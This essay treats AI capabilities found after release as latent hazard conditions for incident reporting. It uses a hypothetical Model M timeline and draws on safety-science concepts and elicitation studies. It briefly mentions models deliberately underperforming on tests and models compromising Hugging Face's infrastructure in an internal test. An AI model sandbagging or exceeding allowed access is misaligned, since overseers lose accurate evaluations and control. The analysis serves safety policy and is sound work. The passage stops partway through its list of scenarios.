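# Capability discoveries as latent hazard conditions rather than events in AI incident reporting

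## What there is to report when a model proves more capable than believed

A capability discovery is a finding, made after an AI model has gone into use, that the model can do something its developer believed it could not do. The finding matters for safety when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments and international bodies are setting up systems for reporting AI incidents, like those that aviation and nuclear power have had for decades. These systems mostly collect reports of events, such as accidents, leaks and misuse. A capability discovery fits awkwardly among them because the model may not have changed since its release, even though people now know more about what it can do.

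When a model proves more capable than its developer believed, it is unclear what the developer should report and from which date. The choice affects how soon a regulator learns of the danger, how long the public is considered to have been exposed to it, and whether anyone checks for harm already done. Developers can misjudge their own models' capabilities more easily than one might expect.

### Capabilities, evaluations and elicitation

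Once trained, a large language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. How well it does a task depends heavily on how people run it. A model may fail at a programming problem when it gets one short question, but solve it when the user adds worked examples, connects it to tools for running code and lets it retry for an hour. A capability is therefore what a model can do when prompted, equipped and run in a specified way, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) and computing power that people use to bring out what a model can do. An evaluation is a test in which someone chooses the tasks and the elicitation, and counts how often the model succeeds.

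Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Each is a declared threshold, a capability level set in advance at which stated duties begin. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated the GPT-5.6 models High. In testing, two of them, Sol and Terra, found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target.

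On its launch page, OpenAI described Sol's result more narrowly. It said that in tests on Chromium and Firefox the model did not produce a working full exploit by itself "under the conditions tested", and that no benchmark threshold covers all the ways people might use a model or pair it with other software. This wording is more accurate, because a model's failure at a task with one form of elicitation does not by itself show that the model cannot do the task.

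*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. A single success proves that a capability is there, but after a failure, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model as well as anyone could. More fine-tuning, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. Failures are still useful evidence, because a casual user is less likely to succeed where skilled testers have failed after weeks of trying every technique they know.

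A more modest goal, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to measure the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would apply. Even this goal has no clear stopping point, because there is always another way to improve the score. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper considers this too conservative to be a good use of their time, and it does not specify how much effort is enough. It also warns that someone may discover a new technique after release, revealing that the model was released without sufficient safeguards.

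*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, shows how much elicitation can matter. Evaluators normally cap how long a model may work, in steps, time, money or tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes). For a long time the cap made little difference because models got stuck early. AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets, on models released before and during November 2025. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

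A single attempt at AISI's full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need to run many tasks and repeat each one several times. An attacker with one target avoids most of that expense, so a budget that looks generous in a test plan may be modest for an attacker. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to fix true success rates precisely, that its tasks were all in cybersecurity, and that work by METR, another evaluation organisation, suggests the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks.

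Developers can also leave a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends that testers use the best enhancements available, and discusses "safety buffers", which are meant to keep a model's dangerous capabilities at an unconcerning level even after further enhancements arrive. It adds that developers may need less of either if they monitor a model's capabilities after release and respond to what they find. A buffer depends on a forecast, and developers do not always publish how they made it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a mark of 25% for how it allows for later enhancements. The framework mentioned a buffer but did not make its purpose explicit, and gave too little detail on the enhancements or the forecasting behind it.

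### Events, conditions and the OECD's definitions

When a later technique reveals a dangerous ability, the people running a reporting system have to decide how to classify what was found. An event happens at a particular time, as when a ship strikes a rock. A condition is a state that lasts over a period, whether or not anyone knows of it, like a crack in the ship's hull. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the crack is also a hazard. Safety scientists call a condition like this latent while it has not yet contributed to an accident. People use "incident" loosely, usually for an event that did harm or came close to it. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not.

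The most widely shared definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which developed them with an expert group. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The listed harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard has the same opening words and list of harms, but the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as hazards.

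A circumstance can exist without happening at any particular moment. On a plain reading, then, a released model that could help someone attack a power grid is already an AI hazard, even if nobody has tried using it for this or knows that it could help. The dormant ability is neither a use nor a malfunction, but it fits the definition under "development", because developing a model with that ability could plausibly lead to harm. Perset and Aranda's clarifications tend to support this reading. They write that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and may be "present at any stage" of its life.

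Other passages favour reading hazards as events. When discussing serious incidents, Perset and Aranda explain the three-part wording by saying that small incidents may add up to a serious one, and they don't mention standing conditions there. They describe near misses as events. Their executive summary calls a hazard "an event where the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful", and the OECD's web article on the definitions, *Name it to tame it*, uses the same short form. A reader who saw only these summaries would conclude that something has to happen before there is a hazard to report. But *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions with "circumstance" in each. The OECD's text therefore appears to leave room for a standing condition, though there is little sign that its drafters had undiscovered capabilities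 in mind. The definitions are also not binding by themselves, since the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

### The documented record

There is still no confirmed case of a developer releasing a model as below a dangerous-capability threshold and later rating the same model above it. One may exist without having come to light, since developers move on quickly to newer models and have little reason to retest an old one with better techniques.

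The nearest thing is the study of token budgets, in which AISI and Irregular measured released models as more capable at hacking than tests with ordinary budgets would have suggested. But they do not name the models, and they report no change in any developer's rating. Older research also points to few recorded cases. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examines when fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model does not show when prompted. The experimenters created their own cases by training models to perform well only when given a password, partly because few natural failures of elicitation were known.

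Neither of two episodes from 2026 is the missing case, in which a developer raises a model's capability rating after releasing it. In July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals in an internal test, had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised a review under its Preparedness Framework, but on 7 August it still listed Sol as High, not Critical. It could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, but it made that judgement before releasing the model.

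The other episode concerns Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the US government placed export controls on the model out of fear that users would jailbreak it, or get around its safeguards. A report from Amazon had convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close. But existing models already had the abilities described in Amazon's report, which were scanning code and explaining how to exploit its flaws. Officials had changed their minds about the safeguards, and nobody had found the model more capable than Anthropic believed.

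We have good reasons to expect late discoveries but no well-documented example of one. This section therefore uses an invented case, which has the advantage that every date is known.

### The case of Model M

Model M is a general-purpose language model that its developer offers to the public. The name refers to one version with one set of weights, which the developer does not change during the period described. Real product names can refer to more than one version at a time. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July version under the same name. The history of M below counts days from release.

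| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The developer releases M, having judged it unable to do a certain dangerous task |
| 10 May | 70 | Someone misuses M for that task, and nobody notices |
| 20 August | 172 | An outside researcher elicits the ability |
| 15 September | 198 | The developer confirms the finding and restricts access |
| 30 September | 213 | The developer declares that M has crossed its threshold |
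| 12 October | 225 | The developer finds the May misuse in its logs |

One possible answer is that the developer should report the discovery. The discovery would be dated 20 August (day 172), or 15 September (day 198) if a finding counts only once the developer has confirmed it.

If the first misuse is what matters, the date is 10 May, day 70. No one could have reported it then. The developer learns of it on day 225, which is 155 days after it happened and 27 days after access was closed off.

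A rule based on declared thresholds sets the date at 30 September, day 213. On that day the developer announces a judgement about the model, which is unchanged from the day before.

The last candidate is the capability itself, treated as a hazardous condition with a beginning and an end rather than a single date. If the capability came with the released version and the restriction actually made it inaccessible, the condition lasted 198 days, from 1 March to 15 September. Both the misuse and the researcher's discovery fall within that period.

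The OECD's definitions do not single out one of these as the thing to report. The misuse in May is an AI incident if it led to harm. If it could have led to harm but did not, it is a near miss, and therefore an AI hazard. The state of affairs from 1 March onwards is also an AI hazard, if "circumstance" has its plain meaning. The researcher's test is an event, but a controlled test need not put anyone in danger, and this one matters because of what it reveals about the preceding 172 days.

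The difference affects what a regulator knows, even one who hears of each item as soon as anyone knows of it. On 1 September, a regulator who collects discoveries has heard from the researcher, while one who collects misuses or threshold crossings has no reports. By 5 October, the threshold declaration has also arrived, but there is still no report of the misuse, although it happened before everything else except the release.

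## Latent conditions, hazards and events in safety science

Accident investigators and engineers have long had to describe dangers that existed before anyone noticed them, but their vocabularies don't quite match. A reporting system's choice of vocabulary affects what Model M's developer would report and what date it would put on the report.

### Dangers that exist before the accident

The best-known terms come from the psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examines disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsize of a ferry at Zeebrugge, and distinguishes two ways in which people contributed to them. Active failures are errors and rule violations that have an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots and control room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage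 may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and breach the system's defences. They mostly come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, and exist well before any recognisable accident sequence begins.

Reason backed this up with figures from nuclear power. An industry body had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance work or from decisions made higher up.

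A rail accident at Waterfall in Australia is one example. The train had a "deadman" pedal, which should stop a train when the driver no longer holds the pedal in position. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) reports that the inquiry found the weight of a driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal down. The weakness was also present on journeys when nothing went wrong.

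By the time of his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason had replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the change to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with Reason. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a latent condition without being an error. This matters for Model M because its developer may have evaluated it competently by the standards of the day and still released it with a dangerous ability. Requiring reports of latent conditions rather than failures lets the developer report that ability without first admitting a mistake.

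The British sociologist Barry Turner had proposed a related idea in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, describes the stages in which he thought disasters develop. At first, things seem normal, and people hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then build up unnoticed during an incubation period. Finally, a precipitating event exposes what had been developing. The blog Leadership Reverie (2022) quotes the accompanying definition of a disaster as "an event, concentrated in time and space", which follows the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate.

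Turner's incubation period consists of events, whereas a latent condition in Reason's sense can persist without anything happening. Model M's history contains both. If the ability came with the released weights, it did not build up over time. But the misuse on 10 May is the kind of event Turner described, because it contradicts what the developer believes about M and goes unrecognised in the logs for five months. Other signs could accumulate, such as a puzzling transcript from a user or a newly published elicitation technique. *Drifting into failure* (2014) describes incubation as a period of gradually increasing but essentially unrecognised risk. That could be true of M even though its weights never change, because its users may get better at eliciting the ability. A report based on Turner's account would therefore cover the missed signs as well as the state of the model.

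### Hazards, exposure and harm

A reporting rule also has to separate the state of the product from circumstances outside it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident only when combined with certain conditions in the system's surroundings. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Aviation Psychology*, she more informally calls hazards "precursor states to accidents" and gives the example of two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Whether they collide depends on other things, such as their headings and how the pilots react.

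The blog Entropic Thoughts explains the practical value of this definition with the example of a child on a ledge. The child can promise to stay at least his own height away from the edge when nobody is below to catch him, but he cannot sensibly promise never to fall, because a fall depends partly on things he does not control. Similarly, the developer of M can control whether the public has access to a model that would help with the dangerous task, but it cannot promise that nobody will ever attempt the task. On Leveson's definition, the hazard is the state in which M has the ability, is open to the public and lacks safeguards that would stop the task. This state lasts from 1 March to 15 September. The person who misuses M in May is one of the outside conditions, and the state would have been hazardous even without that person.

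Product safety standards draw finer distinctions, separating hazards, hazardous situations and harm. The two main texts are ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides committees that write safety standards, and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. A Chinese medical-device standard, *YYT0316 2008* (2008), contains the same definitions and credits those of hazard and harm to Guide 51. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one or more hazards, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For example, acid in a locked cupboard is a hazard, an open bottle of it within a child's reach is a hazardous situation, and a burn is harm.

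A column on ISO 14971 in Outsourced Pharma (2021) adds that a foreseeable sequence of events, typically with a trigger, leads to the hazardous situation. For Model M, the sequence would be an evaluation that missed the ability, followed by the decision to release the model. Misuse then turns exposure into harm. The table assumes M had the ability when its training finished.

| Link in the chain | Model M | Dates |
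|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The ability to do the dangerous task | From the end of training; still in the weights after access ends |
| Hazardous situation | The public can use M for the task | 1 March to 15 September |
| Step to harm | Someone misuses M | 10 May |
| Harm | Any injury or damage that follows | 10 May or later, if at all |

Leveson's "hazard" is therefore close to the standards' "hazardous situation". Two developers could both fill in a "hazard" field correctly but give different dates, one before release under the standards' definition and one on the day of release under Leveson's. They would also disagree about whether restricting access in September ended the hazard. Under Leveson's definition it did, but under the standards' definition it ended only the exposure, since M would be as dangerous as before if someone reopened access or stole the weights.

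A reporting system also cannot rely on people sharing a definition of "hazard". The OHS Body of Knowledge's *Hazard as a concept* (2012) found that some sources treat "hazard" as another word for "risk", and that looking only at occupational safety does not settle the matter. The IEC (2013), the international body for electrical standards, notes in its vocabulary that the French word "risque" can mean either.

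Whether a language model's ability counts as a hazard depends on how broadly "hazard" is defined, because text by itself injures nobody. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* discusses a similar difficulty with medical devices. ISO 14971 lists incorrect information, such as in manuals or on displays, among its examples of hazards, alongside chemicals and electrical energy. The institute points out that wrong information can only be one element in a chain of causes, and that many companies therefore define hazards more narrowly. On a narrow definition, the hazard in M's case would be the malicious code or the pathogen that someone makes with its help. That definition is coherent, but it would be a poor basis for reporting because the developer may never see the code or the pathogen. The broad definition covers the ability itself, which the developer can test and control.

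Neither definition requires anything to have broken. Another column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) warns that the usual engineering methods, which list possible failures and trace their effects, are not enough because a device can do harm without failing. In May, M did what its user asked, so a search for malfunctions would have found nothing.

### Failures that nobody can see until a test

Reliability engineers have a more exact way of dealing with unseen dangers. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines set it out in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense. They called a failure hidden if the crew would not notice it during their normal duties. For example, a broken fire detector in an aircraft engine looks the same as a working one when there is no fire. The crew discovers the fault only through a test or a fire, and a fire would be a second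 failure on top of the first. Nowlan and Heap's remedy was to schedule inspections solely to find such failures.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar category called dangerous undetected failures. These would stop a safety function from working when someone needs it, and the system's automatic self-checks do not catch them. They persist until a scheduled full test, called a proof test, or a real demand reveals them. For the simplest design, with a single channel and negligible repair time, engineers approximate the average probability that the system will fail when needed as

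PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between proof tests. Suppose a shutdown valve fails in this way once in 50 years on average, so that λ is 0.02 a year, and that a technician tests it yearly. The result is 0.01, so the valve would fail to close on about one demand in a hundred. Testing it twice as often would halve this figure.

When a proof test finds a failed valve, the failure began before the test, and the formula counts the time between the two as time without protection. On this view, the researcher's result of 20 August would date the discovery of M's condition but not its onset.

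Dividing the test interval by two makes sense for a valve, which can fail at any time after its last test and so, on average, has been out of order for half the interval when the technician finds it. If M already had the ability on the day of release, the condition had lasted for the full 172 days when the researcher found it, not for 86. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which stem from things like faulty specification or design, and M's case resembles the systematic kind. Frequent testing is therefore of limited help, since a developer that repeats an inadequate evaluation every month will probably get the same reassuring result.

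### Near misses, precursors and vulnerabilities

Reporting systems already have a category for near misses, but a near miss is an event, so the category does not seem to cover a case like M's. When two airliners pass dangerously close to each other without colliding, the cause may be a latent condition, such as a badly designed procedure that puts them on the same path, but that condition existed before the near miss. The third edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", which still refers to something that happens but may make near misses easier to classify, because it fits them as well as accidents.

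An accident precursor is an event or condition that is part of a possible route to a serious accident. On several shuttle flights before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster joints, but the crews returned safely. Each damaged seal was a precursor, and the weak joint design that allowed the damage was a latent condition. The categories can overlap, because analysts may also count a degraded state as a precursor if it makes a serious accident sufficiently more likely.

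A software vulnerability is closer to M's case. Heartbleed, a missing check in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, reached users in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Attackers could have exploited it throughout those two years, whether or not anyone had reported it. But Heartbleed was a mistake in particular lines of code, which programmers could correct without removing anything users wanted. M's dangerous ability may be part of a general skill that users value, such as programming. It also need not expose M's own users to attack, since the victims may never have used the model.

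### The problem of hindsight

Critics of Reason's approach say that "latent" is a label investigators apply once they know the outcome. Young and colleagues make this case with a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in September 1999. The captain told the first officer to abandon the landing, but about four seconds later he changed his mind and pulled back the thrust levers without telling anyone. The Australian investigators, who used Reason's model, identified shortcomings in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues accept that the shortcomings were real, but they think the captain's action, which went against his training, precipitated the whole event. They argue that investigators could find room for improvement in any organisation, so finding deficiencies does not show that they contributed to the accident.

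The same paper finds that Reason's own examples rely on hindsight. An analysis he co-wrote of a windscreen accident lists insufficient stocks of parts and poorly labelled stock drawers among the latent failings. Many workshops presumably have poorly labelled drawers but no accidents. Citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, Young and colleagues say that the causal link between such failings and an accident becomes evident only in hindsight, if even then.

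The categories that researchers use can be broad enough to make this worse. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents*, a study of 154 cases in China, sorts latent conditions under safety culture, safety management system and safety capability. An investigation after an explosion would find a shortfall under at least one of these headings at almost any company. Reason came to share some of this concern, and said in two talks in 2003 that the presence of remote factors does not distinguish accidents from normal operation.

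Larouzee and Le Coze report that Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, considers Reason's model too linear, because it adds latent conditions to unsafe acts, whereas real causes interact and change. Dekker likewise warns that it encourages people to check components separately and lose sight of the whole system. For M, this is a reason to record more than the ability, since the danger also depends on the safeguards, the other software that people connect to the AI model and who is using it. Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's model as systemic, because it covers senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. But they also quote Reason's admission that no crucial experiment could refute it, and that he never intended it as a scientific model at that level.

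That may be acceptable in a teaching aid, but a legal duty to report needs a clearer test. Reason himself warned in 1990 that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, says that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an adverse event occurs. One can therefore reply to the critics that a condition counts if someone can identify it without waiting for an accident and it passes a significance test that the regulator has set in advance. US nuclear rules take roughly this approach, making an unanalyzed condition reportable only if it significantly degrades safety.

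M clearly passes the first half of the test. The researcher found the ability without knowing about the misuse in May, and others can repeat the experiment, so the result does not depend on that misuse. But a manager can also find a badly labelled drawer before an accident, so most of the screening depends on the significance test. For AI models, that test would need to list the dangerous tasks and specify how reliably a model must be able to do them and with how much user effort. Without such limits, every surprising ability of every released model would qualify, including the harmless ones.

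The phrase "can identify" is still open to hindsight bias, because once the researcher has succeeded, it is easy to say that the developer could have found the ability in February if it had tried harder. For reporting, it is enough that somebody has now found the ability by a method that did not start from an accident. A regulator can consider separately whether the developer was at fault for not finding it sooner.

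The reply does less to answer the complaint about causes. The airline could have discovered its weak training for wet runways before the Bangkok accident, and the weakness might have been serious enough to report. On Young and colleagues' account, it would still explain little about why the captain changed his mind. M's ability could also deserve a report even if the person who misused M in May would have managed the task without it. The test can justify reporting a condition, but only further investigation can show whether the condition caused anything. Young and colleagues would probably accept this distinction. They criticise how investigators explain accidents afterwards, and they say they cannot argue with Reason's view that finding and removing latent conditions beforehand is the best way to make a system safer.

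### The ability and the missed evaluation

A dangerous capability also doesn't match most of what Reason meant by a latent condition. His 2000 paper describes a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese between hazards and losses. Every slice has holes, and an accident becomes possible when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Latent conditions can create long-lasting holes, such as untrustworthy alarms or design deficiencies. They can also make errors more likely, for example through understaffing or time pressure. In this model, hazards are separate from both the defences and the latent conditions that weaken them.

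M's ability is a hazard, because it is a property of the model itself and would exist even if every defence worked perfectly. The evaluation that missed it fits Reason's idea of a latent condition much better. The developer relied on the evaluation as a defence, but used too little elicitation to reveal the ability and released the model based on the result. In Reason's terms, the evaluation was an untrustworthy alarm, or a hole in the defences that stayed open from the day of release.

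People who work with the Swiss cheese model do not always distinguish its parts. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 questionnaire in which only 30% of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model identified an active error as one of the holes. If a form asked only for "latent conditions", one developer might therefore report the ability and another the evaluation.

The wider sense of the term, a hazardous condition that has not yet contributed to an accident, does cover M's ability while the public has access to it. But if the misuse on 10 May did harm, the condition contributed to an accident and stopped being latent that day, 102 days before the researcher found it.

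Reason's 1990 paper distinguishes general types of failure from the particular cases, or tokens, in which they appear. Deficient training is a type, and it can produce many tokens. M's underestimated ability is a token, and the developer's way of testing is the type. A report that covered the evaluation as well as the ability would help a regulator look beyond M to other models tested the same way. The paper also borrows a distinction between repair, in which an organisation fixes a problem locally and denies its wider implications, and reform, in which it accepts that the problem is general. Restricting M in September is a repair unless the developer also checks which other models passed the same evaluation.

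The two items also have different dates. The weakness in the evaluation began when the developer chose its tests, some time before 1 March. It continued after the developer restricted M and will last until the developer changes how it tests.

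## Whether the capability was there all along

A report that treats Model M's ability as a hazardous condition needs a date on which the condition began. So far that date has been 1 March, on the assumption that M could already do the task on release and that members of the public could get it to. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. M's weights have not changed since release.
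2. A capability is a disposition of the weights, meaning something the model would do under some form of elicitation. A wine glass is fragile in the same sense, even if nobody ever drops it.
3. Users had access to that elicitation from release.
4. The hazardous condition therefore began at release.

A developer can check its records to see whether the weights have changed. If it updates the model, the argument has to start again from the release of the updated version. The claim about dispositions needs some philosophical argument, and the claim about access is often false. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that success at the task would already have been dangerous on 1 March.

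### What it means for a model to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the fullest account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else about how people run it as background conditions, including the prompt, the connected tools and the settings for choosing each next word.

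They distinguish between having an ability and showing it. In their example, a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he may misidentify them, but he has not lost the ability. Similarly, when a better prompt turns a model's failure into a success, the testers' method has improved while the model's ability has stayed the same.

This suggests that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use something like this definition, but that it credits models with abilities they may lack. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever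 its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call being directed at a task "trying" for short, without claiming that models have intentions.

Testers can often check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. The same check would work on the finding about M. A careless researcher could paste finished attack code into the prompt, ask M to tidy it up and report that M can write attacks. If M's output does not adapt when the researcher describes a different target, M was only copying. Without such a check, almost any model would count as having almost any capability, because a prompt can contain the answer.

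The account supports the idea that M had the ability before anyone saw it. It also explains how a model can pass a safety test by refusing to help. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it less likely to try but doesn't much change what would happen if it did.

The definition requires only that suitable background conditions exist, whether or not anyone knew of them, could afford them or had permission to use them. M has therefore had the ability since the end of training, even if the only elicitation that works is a tool that nobody will invent for ten years. This is a reasonable way to describe the model, but a poor way to decide when it became dangerous to the public.

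Harding and Sharadin also describe a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability, which is what a model can do where people actually use it. The developer's settings are held fixed, and only what users control can vary, which in a chat application is usually the prompt. They imagine a content filter that catches every harmful output. The filter masks the model's general ability without removing it, so the model lacks the ability only in that deployment. A regulator needs this narrower sense to work out how long the public was exposed to M.

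Even the narrower sense leaves out what people can do with a model's help, for example whether an inexperienced programmer could use it to write malware. Harding and Sharadin set this question aside, but for reporting it matters more than what the model can do by itself. The answer depends on the user's skill and money as well as on the weights.

### Newly known and newly dangerous

On 20 August, M goes from being a model that people believe is safe to one that a researcher knows is dangerous. Philosophers call this a mere Cambridge change, Peter Geach's term for a case in which a new description becomes true of something that has not itself changed. For example, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby, even if he is asleep on another continent. The researcher's finding changes what people know about M, so the new description alone does not make 20 August the onset date.

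The fact that M never changed does not show that it was always dangerous. Suppose that in April someone publishes a tool that lets M do the task for the first time. The public is then in more danger than it was the day before, even though M is the same. M can therefore become dangerous, and not just become known to be dangerous, while its weights stay the same. Dating the hazard requires checking whether anything changed that affected what people could do with M, or what harm they could do with it.

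*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes a similar distinction in a plan for responding when a developer's checks before release fall short. The abstract separates cases where "very dangerous models are deployed" from those where "deployed models become very dangerous". The introduction rewords the second case as "the continued availability of deployed models becomes very dangerous". This wording is better for a model with fixed weights, because it is leaving the model open to the public that becomes dangerous.

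O'Brien and colleagues trace the risks to two sources. Assessments before release may miss something, or someone may improve a model's performance after release, for instance with external tools, new agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and carry out many steps by itself) or automated prompt writing. They also include unassessed updates to the model, but these change the model and so fall outside M's case. They were writing about how to respond, and a developer may need to restrict access quickly whichever source is responsible. But the onset date depends heavily on the source, which can't be determined from the researcher's success in August alone.

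### How far scores depend on elicitation

Recent tests show how much performance can vary with the same weights. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 on unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test and control what it can remember. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

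Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, and ARC Prize published both on the same day. These two scores came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, and at the low setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Testing at the highest setting cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the other. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing developers' models, and the other a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own features. The relevant harness for an onset date is whichever one users could have had.

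OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original test, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. Both settings were already in use in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so ordinary users had a better-performing system than the official test had measured. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also show a large gain from similar changes. The games are not dangerous, but the same finding about a dangerous capability would have been close to a real case of Model M.

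Measured capability also depends on the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* rates models by the length of hacking task they have an 80% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

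Extra budget does not help on every benchmark, though. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without it. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on a test of advanced mathematics added 11.7 percentage points on average, although this was on only 12 problems and the gains varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, scores rose 11.9 points when the limit went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A far larger increase added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark. Scores on a software engineering benchmark also rose 0.3 points, though its usual limit was already about 16 million tokens.

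On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25.2 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 if they were not. This matters for misuse because attackers can sometimes get such feedback easily. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether the attempt worked, while someone who asks for help with a biological weapon may have to do slow laboratory work to find out. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a small gain in their study may reflect how they ran the test, and that other tools might produce larger gains.

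Some models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which would make a low score even less informative. But if a harness or budget can make this much difference, users may not have been able to use a newly found ability at release, so it matters when they first had that harness or budget.

### Five versions of Model M

In five hypothetical versions of M's history, the release, misuse, discovery and restriction happen on the same dates. The versions differ only in what made the task possible or dangerous.

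In the simplest version, a plain prompt would have got anyone the help they wanted from the first day, but the developer's testers had used a clumsy format or a harness that discarded M's notes. All the premises hold, so the condition began on 1 March and lasted 198 days.

**A new public tool** changes the date the condition began. Suppose M could not do the task in March with any available software, and on 20 April programmers publish an agent framework that makes it possible. The condition began on 20 April and lasted 148 days. Harding and Sharadin suggest that very complex software around a model may amount to a new model. That would affect which product a report should name, but the date would still be 20 April, because nobody could have done the damage before then.

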